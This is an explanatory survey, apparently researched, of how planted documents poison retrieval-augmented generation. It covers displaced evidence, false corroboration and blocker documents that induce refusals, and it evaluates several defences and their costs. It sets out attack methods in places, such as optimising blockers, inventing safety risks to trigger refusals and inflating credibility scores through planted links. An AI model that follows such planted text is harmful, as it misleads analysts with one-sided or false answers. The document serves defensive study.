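Suppose an analyst asks a RAG system about a hacking group, a supplier or a drug and gets a short summary with three citations. If someone has planted documents in the collection, the summary may contain a false claim. It may also mislead even if every sentence is accurate, because the reports that would have changed the analyst's mind never reached the language model. The analyst can look up the claims in the summary, but nothing in it shows that those reports are missing.

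### Three reports and five planted documents

Suppose three reports are relevant to a question, and the retriever ranks them 4th, 7th and 9th. An attacker adds five documents to the collection, and they take the first five places, pushing the reports down to 9th, 12th and 14th. If k is 10, the language model now receives one of the reports instead of all three.

A report at rank r stays in the top-k after p planted documents enter above it only if r + p is no more than k. One planted document would have moved the reports to 5th, 8th and 10th, and the model would still have received all three. A second would have pushed out the lowest-ranked report. The damage from five planted documents depends heavily on k.

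| k | Relevant reports before the attack | Relevant reports after | Planted documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

When k is 5, all the text the model receives is planted. Raising k to 20 reduces the planted share to a quarter, and no reports are lost. nDCG@10 falls from 0.50 to 0.14, while target exposure for this question would be the same with one planted document or five.

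The analyst sees no sign of this. The system returns ten results with or without the attack, so the list never looks short, and the citations include only documents that the model received. The analyst could notice the loss only by seeing the ranking from before the attack or by already knowing that the other two reports exist. Many attacks would remove less evidence than this one. In Sung and colleagues' tests, for example, planted documents mostly pushed relevant ones lower in the top ten without removing them all.

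### What the analyst gets instead

Suppose the question is about a drug, and the three reports describe its side effects. The model might repeat a false claim from a planted document that the drug has none. The planted documents could instead describe the drug's real benefits at length and push the three reports out of the top-k. The summary would then be one-sided because it omits the side effects, even though it contains no false sentences.

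If several planted documents make the same claim under different names, the summary may present them as several sources that agree. This false corroboration can make a false or one-sided answer more convincing. The system might also refuse to answer, citing a lack of information or a safety concern, even though the collection contains what the analyst needs.

Zou and colleagues' attack success rate counts only the cases where the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. Pereira and colleagues count manipulated answers, correct answers and refusals separately, but a one-sided answer could still pass as correct. A better test for one-sidedness would check how much of the subject the retrieved texts cover. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes such a measure, CRUX, which scores the texts by how many different sub-questions they can answer. Five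 documents about the drug's benefits would score poorly if one of the sub-questions concerned side effects.

### Health questions with good and bad evidence

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues measured how misleading documents change answers about medical treatments. They used 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other conditions. For each question, human assessors had already labelled documents as helpful if they agreed with the medical consensus and harmful if they contradicted it. The researchers added documents that a language model had written to mislead. The most damaging were written from scratch to support the wrong answer, rather than adapted from existing documents.

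The test leaves out retrieval because the language model received the documents directly. The table shows how often the model's answer was correct about the treatment when the question was worded neutrally and the model received one document or none.

| Document supplied | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 | GPT-4.1, other conditions | GPT-5, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 81.6% |
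| Helpful | 95.3% | 94.8% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| Harmful, written by people | 70.3% | 80.2% | 37.7% | 43.4% |
| Written by a model to support the wrong answer | 19.2% | 31.1% | 4.4% | 2.6% |

Both models answered most questions correctly without retrieved documents, but one misleading document usually changed the answer. They were misled less often on questions about COVID-19. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained the models more heavily against misinformation about the pandemic, but the study didn't test this. The COVID-19 documents also came from different kinds of website than the others, which could explain the difference.

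A helpful document in the same context repaired part of the damage. For conditions other than COVID-19, with questions worded to lean towards the correct answer, GPT-4.1 was right 92.5% of the time without any documents and 1.7% of the time with only the most damaging kind. Adding a helpful document raised this to 39.1% when it came first and 45.0% when it came second, which is less than half of the loss recovered.

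The ratio of helpful to misleading passages affected accuracy much more than their order did. When Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 eight helpful passages and two misleading ones together, it answered every question correctly, whichever kind of misleading text they used. With two helpful passages and eight of the most damaging ones, it was right 4.35% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 23 questions, where 4.35% is one correct answer, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

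In the worked example with a k of 10, only one relevant report remains in the results, alongside five planted documents and four others. The health results suggest that one relevant report would often not be enough to correct the answer, although the four other documents might help.

Amirshahi and colleagues also used a reranker to select the ten passages. More than nine of the ten selected passages were written to mislead, and GPT-4.1 answered neutrally worded questions correctly 24.9% of the time on COVID-19 and 13.0% on other conditions. These results are weak evidence about ordinary collections, because 77% to 79% of the candidate documents were misleading before reranking.

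The wording of the analyst's question also affects accuracy. When a question about the other conditions assumed the wrong answer, GPT-4.1 was right 66.7% of the time without documents, compared with 88.9% for neutral wording. One helpful document raised the 66.7% to 93.0%. An analyst who starts with a mistaken suspicion can therefore lose more accuracy when planted documents push out the helpful ones.

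### When does a model follow planted text?

Studies seem to disagree about whether language models rely on documents over their own knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments. Models ignored a passage about 47% of the time when researchers had swapped the correct name in it for a wrong one. They changed their answers about 96% of the time when researchers wrote fluent passages supporting a wrong answer. A document written to deceive is more like these fluent passages. *Three Regimes* also cites evidence that models almost stop using their own knowledge when many retrieved passages support the same claim.

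*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt an error more often when it matches an answer they were already likely to give. A test that plants arbitrary wrong answers may therefore underestimate what a careful attacker could do.

Models also respond to where a claim seems to come from. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables with conflicting values for one fact, such as a person's nationality. The people, places and products were fictional, so the models couldn't rely on training. The models tended to choose values from governments over those from newspapers, and values from newspapers over those from private individuals and social media users.

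An attacker can attribute a planted document to an official source. According to *Evidence Integration*, this attribution changes how much weight a model gives the text, even when nothing verifies it. However, *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* cites research in which models largely ignored signs of credibility and favoured whichever text was most relevant to the question. Both findings could be right. In *Evidence Integration*, Schuster and colleagues used tables that differed only in their source and the disputed fact, so the tables were equally relevant, whereas real documents differ in many other ways.

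An analyst may not learn that the evidence conflicts. Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third option, that the question couldn't be answered. Most models still usually picked one of the two tables, although nothing in the tables showed which was correct. Without source labels, the average probability of choosing the third option was 0.2% in the smallest OLMo-2 model and 59.4% in one of the Qwen2.5 models. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes two answers that faithfully repeated a forum joke and a satirical article. The model's own knowledge contradicted these claims, but nothing in the answers showed this.

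### When several documents are really one source

Analysts have good reason to trust a claim more when independent sources agree on it. Suppose an analyst gives a claim even odds of being true, and thinks a genuine report of it is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Three independent reports raise them to 27 to 1, or 96%.

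If the second and third reports only copy the first, the odds should stay at 3 to 1. If an attacker planted all three and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, they provide no evidence, and the probability should stay at 50%. An analyst who takes them for independent reports will instead be 96% sure.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that the newsroom two-source rule requires two independent sources, not just two publications. People don't reliably apply such a rule on their own. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites human studies of correlation neglect, the habit of treating related reports as independent, and of the illusion of consensus, in which people mistake one repeated source for wide agreement.

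Language models make a similar mistake. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models favoured paraphrases of one piece of evidence over independent pieces when the evidence contained no contradictions. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less trusted source could reverse a model's preference for a more trusted source.

The evidence on exact copies is mixed. *Evidence Integration* found that most models heavily discount them, and *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* cites an experiment in which duplicating a retrieved text did not change the correctness of the answers. Discounting exact copies offers little protection, because an attacker can easily have a language model word each planted document differently.

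Copied databases can also create false corroboration, because an analyst who sees the same claim in two internal databases may be looking at one planted document that both imported. Pereira and colleagues compared systems with one database to systems with two copies of it. Adding an unpoisoned copy moved the planted document down the ranking by about 1.7 places on average, possibly because every genuine document now appeared twice. Poisoning both copies moved it back up by about 1.6 places and increased its influence on the answers.

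### Documents that stop the system answering

When a system refuses to answer a question, a fact-checker has no claim to test. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) studies blocker documents, which an attacker plants to stop a system from answering a chosen question. For example, a business might want to suppress bad reviews, or a person might want to hide a criminal record.

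"Machine Against the RAG" describes blockers, documents planted to make a system refuse to answer a particular question. Each blocker opens with a copy of that question. In the main version, the attacker finds the rest of the text by trial and error, making small changes and keeping those that bring the system's reply closer to a refusal. The attacker doesn't need to know which retriever or language model the system uses.

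Shafran and colleagues planted one blocker per question in systems that retrieved five texts, and the blocker was among those five more than 97% of the time. Across six small open models, it stopped between 28% and 73% of the answers the system had given before. The refusals looked ordinary. For example, one model was asked how many seasons the series *Goliath* has and replied that the retrieved text didn't give the number.

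A blocker takes only one of the five places, so the other four texts were still genuine. The researchers also checked that the refusals were caused by the blocker's wording, not by the loss of the text it replaced. The analyst therefore loses all the evidence at the last step, after the system has retrieved most of it. A measure of evidence displacement would count at most one missing document.

The attack has serious limits. Blockers written for the small models stopped at most 13% of answers on eight larger ones, including GPT-4o. Rewording the question cut the success rate to between 2% and 16%, although the system usually still retrieved the blocker. Retrieving 10 texts instead of 3 cut the success rate from 72% to 26% with Vicuna-7B, but only from 60% to 51% with Llama-2-7B.

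Writing a blocker also took 160 rounds on average, with 32 new versions tried in each, so the attacker would have to edit a document and query the system about 5,000 times. An operator could notice that many edits and queries. Software can also easily detect the finished text because it is gibberish.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the method on newer models in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*. With GPT-5.2 and questions from Natural Questions, the method caused refusals 21.5% of the time, or 5.0% after a filter for planted instructions. PoisonedRAG, which generates fluent text, caused refusals 42.8% of the time before the filter and 28.7% after it.

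Li and colleagues then tested their own attack, which surrounds the subject with invented legal or safety risks so that the model judges an answer to be improper. Across nine models and three question sets, they report that it was the most successful attack after filtering, beating the average of the best earlier attacks by 67.3% in relative terms. A more cautious model might be easier to block this way. Shafran and colleagues found some evidence of this, since the model that one benchmark rated most trustworthy was also the easiest to jam, but they compared only three models.

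### A poisoned threat-intelligence collection

Security analysts depend on a constant flow of reports about hacking groups, malware and software flaws, from sources of uneven quality. In *RAG-H*, Ceraku tested how poisoning affects a collection of 300 such documents. Most came from MITRE and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and 90 contained misleading claims or planted instructions.

Two systems answered 100 automatically generated questions using GPT-4o mini and a k of 5. The ordinary system ranked documents by embedding similarity. The defended system also scored their credibility, removed lines that looked like instructions to the model, and passed uncertain cases to an analyst. The defended system needed an analyst's approval before taking a drastic step, such as cutting a computer off from the network.

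With the ordinary system, the median number of poisoned documents in the top five was about three. The defences reduced it to about two. Since 30% of the collection was poisoned, random selection would have averaged 1.5, so even the defended system typically retrieved more poisoned documents than chance would. Ceraku doesn't report how many relevant documents the poisoned ones displaced.

The test counted an answer as correct only if it contained the expected identifier for an attack technique or software flaw and cited supporting evidence. By that standard, the defended system was less accurate than the ordinary one on the clean collection, and poisoning lowered its accuracy more. Ceraku explains that the defended system often declined to answer or asked for a review, and the test counted both as errors. The ordinary system answered every time and never flagged an answer for checking.

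A request for review is much safer than a false answer, but it still helps attackers who want to delay an investigation or bury one report among many, because each request takes up a busy analyst's time.

The experiment can't show which control helped most. Ceraku concludes that the controls work best together at reducing what the paper calls the Poison Impact Rate, but gives no value for that rate and no separate results for each control. The collection was also small and heavily poisoned.

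### What can a person notice?

An analyst can open a citation to check that the document supports a claim in the summary, but a planted document passes this check because the attacker wrote it to support that claim. Comparing the cited documents might reveal signs of false corroboration, such as shared details with no original source named. Neither check would reveal a relevant report that the planted documents had pushed too far down the ranking to be retrieved.

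Ceraku cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues and a SANS Institute industry survey, which both found that security analysts reject an AI system's help when they can't see why it selected a piece of evidence. But the explanation that a document ranked first because it closely matched the question would also be true of a planted document.

An unbalanced set of results can also sway an analyst who reads the documents instead of the summary. Pogacar and colleagues showed that skewed evidence affects human judgement, and Amirshahi and colleagues modelled their ten-passage test on that work.

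Neither the health study nor *RAG-H* measured how often people catch the problem. In the health study, Amirshahi and colleagues had a language model judge the answers. In *RAG-H*, Ceraku simulated the analysts' feedback and lists a trial with practising analysts as a next step. The safeguard in *RAG-H* sends doubtful cases to an analyst and depends on the analyst making a better decision than the system did. The analyst sees the proposed action, a trust score, any contradictions the system detected and the evidence it retrieved. If planted documents have already pushed the relevant report out of that evidence, the analyst won't see it either.

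## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

When planted documents push reports out of the results, an analyst can't see which ones are missing, so the system has to provide the protection. Operators can act before a document enters the index, while the retriever ranks it, while the language model writes an answer, or after someone doubts that answer. Every defence also makes mistakes on questions nobody has attacked. Most questions in a working system are of this kind, so a defence that loses a little evidence on each can do more harm than the attacks it stops.

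Attacks adapted to a known defence often recover some of their effectiveness. Results from tests where the attacker didn't know about the defence are therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast of how well it will work.

### Before indexing

The simplest control is to limit who can add text. A company might index only files from its own staff and approved publishers, and keep support tickets, web pages and incoming email in a separate index for questions that need them. Every attack on a RAG system in the earlier sections starts with a document in the collection, so this control works whatever the document's wording. It fails against insiders and compromised publishers, and the company loses any useful material in the excluded sources. Benchmarks rarely measure this trade-off, because they start with the planted document already in place.

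A provenance record, stored with each chunk, shows where the text came from, who submitted it and when. An operator who finds a planted document can use these records to remove everything else from the same submitter, or to check whether several documents that agree have separate origins. The records don't lower a planted document's rank.

Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people, whatever their background, couldn't tell generated threat intelligence from genuine reports. The paper's own defence scores each document by how much other documents in the collection support it.

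AuthRank adapts PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Threat reports seldom link to one another, so a language model compares pairs of similar documents and rates from 0 to 1 how far the newer one continues the older one's discussion. That rating becomes the weight of a link from the newer document to the older. Each document then passes part of its score along its links:

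$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1-\beta}{n} + \beta \sum_{e \to d} \text{share}(e \to d)\cdot \text{score}(e)$$

Here n is the number of documents, β is 0.85, and the share is the fraction of document e's total link weight that goes to d. Old documents' scores gradually fall, and new documents score higher if their authors' earlier work is well supported. For each question, the system uses similarity to retrieve twice as many chunks as it needs, then keeps the half with the higher AuthRank scores.

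On MS MARCO, with one to five planted documents per question, AuthRank raised accuracy by about 10 to 15 percentage points in most cases. The threat-intelligence test was much smaller. It used five questions about hacking groups, ten planted chunks for each question, and a collection of about 300 excerpts. The system answered four questions correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which it had retrieved only planted text. In another example, an attacker published a blog post describing a domain as harmless, then used the domain to spread malware. The language model repeated the claim without AuthRank but replied that it didn't know when AuthRank was used.

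The main drawback is that AuthRank can suppress new information. The first genuine report of a threat has no later documents building on it, so it scores low, much as a planted report does. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't measure how often it happens.

They also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the score. An attacker who did could raise a planted document's score by linking to it from other planted documents. A document with no incoming links scores 0.15/n. If ten such documents each linked only to an eleventh, the eleventh would score (0.15 + 0.85 × 10 × 0.15)/n, which is 9.5 times as much. One of the remedies the researchers plan to study, starting the calculation from a small set of verified authors, might prevent this. The *RAG-H* system also scored credibility, but its test didn't separate the effect of that score from those of the other controls.

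### Filters for improbable text

Much optimised text is gibberish, so an operator might reject any document to which a language model assigns a low probability. The usual measure is perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 100 equally likely tokens.

In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to the model. On Natural Questions, ordinary documents scored 143 and documents with tokens optimised for the ANCE retriever scored 5,726, so a filter that rejects high-perplexity text could easily separate them. But documents with a copied question scored 119, and documents from AdvRAGgen, a language model trained to work the question into a text without copying it, scored 74. A filter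 strict enough to reject these two kinds would reject ordinary documents first.

Paraphrasing every document before indexing had the same weakness, because it disrupted optimised tokens but not readable planted text. A word-overlap filter like the one Sung and colleagues tried can catch copied questions, but it also discards good documents. None of these filters catches a fluent document that covers the question's subject without copying its wording.

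### Does the match depend on a small part of the document?

RAGPart, one of the two defences that Pathmanathan and colleagues propose, favours documents that match the question throughout over documents that match it in one place. In the main setting, it divides each document into five fragments and embeds each fragment separately. It then averages the embeddings within every possible group of three fragments. This gives each document ten embeddings, one in each of ten indexes. When a question arrives, the system searches all ten indexes and passes on the documents that appear most often in the results.

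Suppose a planted document has five fragments. One is a copy of the question, so its cosine to the question is 1, and the other four are unrelated to the question and to one another. Four of the ten groups of three fragments leave out the copy and score 0. The other six average the copy with two unrelated fragments and score 1/√3, or about 0.58. A genuine document whose fragments each have a cosine of 0.6 to the question scores at least 0.6 in every group, so it ranks above the planted document in all ten indexes.

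RAGPart's defence depends on averaging the fragments' embeddings outside the encoder. Xian and colleagues found that encoders preserve a copied question better than simple averaging would, and RAGPart removes that advantage. When the three fragments were instead joined into one text before embedding, planted documents with copied questions still reached the results for 29% to 67% of questions on FiQA, depending on the retriever, compared with at most 1% when the embeddings were averaged.

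RAGPart also lowers the ranking of a genuine document that answers the question in one fragment and covers other subjects in the rest, because the same arithmetic applies to it.

For each candidate document retrieved for a question, RAGMask hides a short span of tokens, recomputes the document's similarity to the question, and repeats this along the whole document. If hiding a span lowers the similarity by more than a set threshold, RAGMask removes those tokens permanently. It then reranks the candidates using the remaining tokens. RAGMask needs no extra indexes, but it runs the encoder many more times. With 20 candidates of 200 tokens each and masks of ten tokens, the encoder runs 400 times per question.

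The table shows results on Natural Questions. Exposure is the share of questions for which the results included at least one planted document with a copied question. The last three columns show how often the system found at least one relevant document when there was no attack.

| Retriever | Exposure, no defence | Exposure, RAGPart | Exposure, RAGMask | Relevant found, no defence | Relevant found, RAGPart | Relevant found, RAGMask |
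|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 3% | 4% | 78% | 54% | 69% |
| ANCE | 68% | 0% | 8% | 55% | 18% | 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 73% | 0% | 9% | 94% | 76% | 80% |
| GTE Large | 63% | 2% | 4% | 69% | 49% | 59% |

Both defences stopped nearly all the planted documents, and they did almost as well against AdvRAGgen's. However, RAGPart lowered the success rate on clean questions by 18 to 37 percentage points, and RAGMask lowered it by 9 to 20. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe this drop as minimal, which seems inconsistent with the figures. With ANCE, RAGPart found nothing relevant for two-thirds of the questions on which the undefended retriever had succeeded. Some losses also go uncounted, because a question still counts as a success if the defence removes two of three relevant documents.

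RAGMask can do less harm to clean retrieval with other settings. In one test on FiQA, with masks of 25 tokens and a threshold of 0.05, exposure to AdvRAGgen's documents fell from 95% to 9%, while the share of clean questions with a relevant result fell only from 74% to 71%. However, something other than the masking may explain part of the improvement. With a threshold of 0.5, RAGMask should remove almost nothing, and clean results didn't change, yet exposure still fell to 57%.

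The larger problem is that each planted document in the test was made by adding bait to a randomly chosen document that was irrelevant to the question. A document that falsely names Berlin as the capital of France matches a question about that capital throughout, so there is no small part for the defences to find. Pathmanathan and colleagues accept that their defences can't stop such documents. PoisonedRAG's false claims about HotpotQA questions were of this kind, and ranked just as well without the question copied into them.

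The researchers also did not test an attacker who knew about either defence. They argue that beating RAGPart's average would take fragments with unusually long vectors, which an operator could detect. But an attacker could instead spread relevant text over more fragments. Their analysis assumes that a group of three is harmful only if it contains at least two poisoned fragments. With two poisoned fragments out of five, three of the ten possible groups are harmful, and the genuine documents win the vote. With three poisoned fragments, seven groups are harmful, and the condition for safety no longer holds.

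### How stable is the score?

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) checks whether a document's similarity score reacts erratically to small random disturbances. It compares each candidate document with the question about 20 times, each time dropping some of the document's tokens and some of the encoder's internal values. After each run, it computes a gradient, which shows how a small set of the encoder's weights would have to change to raise the score fastest. The gradients should point in similar directions if the score depends on many words, but may change direction if it depends on a few optimised tokens and one of them is dropped.

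For gradients g₁ to g_R, ProGRank measures agreement as

$$\text{Rep} = \frac{\left|\frac{1}{R}\sum_r g_r\right|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_r |g_r|^2}}$$

Rep is 1 when every run gives the same gradient. If half the runs gave (1, 0) and half gave (0, 1), the average would be (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71, and Rep would also be 0.71. ProGRank penalises low agreement by −log(Rep), which is about 0.35 in this case. It adds a second penalty based on the runs furthest from the average, then subtracts a weighted sum of the two penalties from the document's similarity score.

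ProGRank has better evidence behind it than most defences. Yin and colleagues tested it with three attacks, three retrievers and three language models. Without a defence, a judging model labelled 76% to 91% of answers as the attacker's, averaged over the attacks and depending on the question set. With ProGRank, that average fell to 0% on all three question sets. The researchers also tried texts designed to evade ProGRank, which succeeded for only 1.6% to 3.4% of questions.

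ProGRank's evaluation covers a narrow range of conditions. Each question had its own pool of only 50 genuine passages, far fewer than a real retriever searches. All three attacks used optimised tokens, which ProGRank is designed to detect. The researchers don't claim that every planted passage has an unstable score, and a fluent false report might well have a stable one. Some of the standard deviations in the attack results are also too large for their averages, which is a reason not to take the zeros literally.

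On clean questions, ProGRank lowered answer quality on HotpotQA from 0.44 to 0.30, measured by word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On MS MARCO, a similar score fell from 0.24 to 0.20. On Natural Questions, the share of exact answers rose from 17.5% to 22.5%, but the reported averages and standard deviations are consistent with two runs of 20 questions each, in which case the gain is two extra correct answers out of 40. The defence took about 4.7 seconds per question. It also requires the encoder's weights, or a substitute model if the embedding provider keeps them private.

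### Several checks in a row

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) puts three checks between the retriever and the language model. It first re-embeds the 50 retrieved documents with a second embedding model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest. Next, it rejects documents whose first 20 tokens overlap heavily with the question. Finally, a language model answers the question from its own knowledge, then examines each document separately and discards those that clearly contradict its answer.

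The table shows how often the attack succeeded on Natural Questions with different combinations of checks.

| Checks in use | Copied question | Optimised tokens | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | about 74% | 0 |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% | 0.01 s |
| Overlap | 4% | about 71% | 0.01 s |
| Language model | 68% | about 71% | 2.9 s |
| Clustering and overlap | 3% | 53% | 0.01 s |
| Clustering and language model | 11% | 28% | 2.3 s |
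| All three | 9% | 28% | 15.2 s |

Against copied questions, the overlap check provides nearly all the protection, and the full set of checks does slightly worse than the first two alone. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute the drop to the language model discarding genuine passages.

The researchers then tested an attacker who knows about TRIS and paraphrases the question. Almost all the planted documents still reached the top 50. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 45% of the time without a defence and 32% with the first two checks, which had reduced the success rate to 3% before the attacker adapted. Adding the language model check lowered the rate to 15% but took another 16 to 19 seconds per question. The researchers haven't tested attackers who also know which second embedding model TRIS uses.

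The paper's "clean accuracy" can mislead, because it measures correct answers while the system is under attack. On that measure, TRIS scored 74% on Natural Questions and 58% on HotpotQA, compared with 76% and 74% for an undefended system without an attack. This shows a good recovery, but not how much accuracy TRIS loses when there is no attack. The paraphrasing test gives a hint, because on Natural Questions the clustering check removed about 17 of the 50 documents for each question, and only two or three of those were planted. The other 14 or so were genuine, though the test doesn't show how many were relevant.

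Clustering also needs many retrieved documents. With only five, attacks still succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. A system that normally retrieves five would have to retrieve more, filter them, and then shorten the list.

The language model check depends on what the model already knows. On ten questions about events after its training, it made no judgement on any document. This is safe, but it gives no protection on the subjects companies install RAG for. The check also keeps a contradicting document if there is evidence of a legitimate update. CorruptRAG's planted texts present the correct answer as outdated, so they might fall under that exception, but the paper doesn't test them.

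### Guarantees when the model answers

Some defences limit how much planted documents can influence the answer after they are retrieved. RobustRAG has the language model answer from each document separately, then builds a final answer from the words that recur across those answers, so one planted document can corrupt only one of them. This gives a mathematical guarantee, but Pathmanathan and colleagues object that the method needs enough relevant documents that each answer the question alone. It is also slow. In tests by Bin Munir and colleagues, a simplified version needed 31 to 36 language model calls per question. At that version's best setting, attacks succeeded 7% of the time on Natural Questions and 3% on HotpotQA, and accuracy under attack was 37% and 67% respectively. These results come from only 30 questions per dataset.

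ReliabilityRAG, which Shen, Imana and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, looks for the largest set of retrieved documents in which no two contradict each other, giving preference to more reliable documents. The language model then answers from that set. In web search, a page's position in the search results can serve as the measure of reliability.

If the system retrieves seven genuine documents that agree and three planted ones that contradict them, the largest consistent set is the seven genuine documents. If it retrieves four genuine documents and six planted ones that agree, the largest set is the six planted documents. The guarantee therefore assumes a limit on how many retrieved documents are planted. Within that limit, it also covers adapted attacks, which experiments on particular attacks cannot establish. The guarantee would not apply in Zou and colleagues' main tests, where nearly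 all of the top five documents were planted.

The guarantee also assumes that attackers can't easily make their documents look reliable. Search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation, so a page's rank in their results is some evidence of its source's reliability. In a collection ranked only by embedding similarity, an attacker may have written the planted text to rank highly, so treating rank as a sign of reliability would favour that text.

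Shen and colleagues report better protection than earlier methods and high accuracy without attacks, including for long answers. For large numbers of documents, they replace the exact search with a faster sampling method, which keeps only part of the guarantee. The design also makes the defence likely to discard a correct report that contradicts a mistaken majority. It could also keep all the planted documents that describe only a drug's benefits, because they might not contradict any other document.

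### Tracing an answer to its source

When someone doubts an answer, the operator needs to know which document caused it. RAGForensics starts from the suspicious answer and uses a language model to search the collection for texts that support it. This can guide a clean-up, but only after somebody has noticed that the answer is wrong.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a method that tries to find the planted answer before the model replies. TRACE calculates how strongly each token in a retrieved document pushes the language model towards beginning an answer. It collects the most influential words from each document, leaving out punctuation, common words and the words of the question, and looks for ones that recur across several documents. It then does a second calculation to test whether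 those words have a consistent influence. If they do, TRACE raises an alert, and the words often reveal the answer the attacker wanted.

In its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95% to 100% of PoisonedRAG attacks across three language models, compared with 85% to 99% for RAGForensics. TRACE took 1 to 9 seconds per question, while RAGForensics took 5 to 17. A more balanced setting of TRACE detected about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. If one question in 1,000 were attacked, that setting would produce roughly 150 alerts for every real attack it detected. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using TRACE for a first screening, with further checks before anything is blocked.

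Agreement among genuine passages causes many of the false alarms. In 17 cases where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. TRACE detects when several documents favour the same answer, but not whether that answer is true.

When an attacker plants only one document, there is no repetition across planted documents for TRACE to detect. Chen and colleagues argue that attacks with few planted documents are less effective, but CorruptRAG and AuthChain usually succeeded with a single planted text. Chen and colleagues didn't test attacks adapted to TRACE. TRACE also needs the language model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

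### What an operator can measure

Published results come from other people's collections, so operators have to repeat the important measurements on their own. The first is exposure to planted test documents. The operator copies the index so that no user sees the test, then adds harmless documents written for a sample of real questions. Some should repeat the question and others should paraphrase it or cover its subject fluently, because a defence can stop one kind and miss the rest. The operator then searches with the same questions and calculates target exposure. Yin and colleagues also measure the share of all planted documents that are retrieved, which distinguishes one planted result from five. A result of zero is weak evidence unless the sample is large. If none of 100 questions retrieves a planted document, the true rate could still be about 3%.

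The operator can use the same test to measure how much relevant evidence survives. For questions with known relevant documents, the operator divides the number still in the top-k by the number that were there before any attack or defence. In the earlier example, where planted documents pushed two of three reports out of the top ten, a third of the evidence remained. The operator should run this test with the defence on, first without planted documents to measure the loss on clean questions, then with them to see whether the defence recovers more evidence than it removes.

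Logs can show which documents are retrieved for unusually many questions. If a system retrieves k chunks for each of Q questions from a collection of D chunks, the average chunk is retrieved Qk/D times. With 10,000 questions, a k of 10 and a million chunks, the average is 0.1, so a chunk retrieved 300 times is worth checking, though it may just be a good page of frequently asked questions. Counting within each topic as well helps to find documents aimed at one subject, which Habler and colleagues' scan of a whole collection missed. Neither count will find a document written for a single question.

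Source diversity shows how many origins the retrieved evidence really has. If pᵢ is the share of the top-k that comes from source i, the effective number of sources is

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If ten retrieved chunks come from ten sources, N is 10. If five come from one source and the other five from five different sources, the squared shares sum to 0.25 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.30, so N is 1/0.30, or about 3.3, even though there are six sources. A sudden drop in N for a familiar question could mean that one submitter has filled the results. An attacker can publish under several names, so the operator should group documents by account, submission date and shared text as well as by stated author. A low N isn't always suspicious, because only one organisation has information on some questions, such as those about a product's technical specification.
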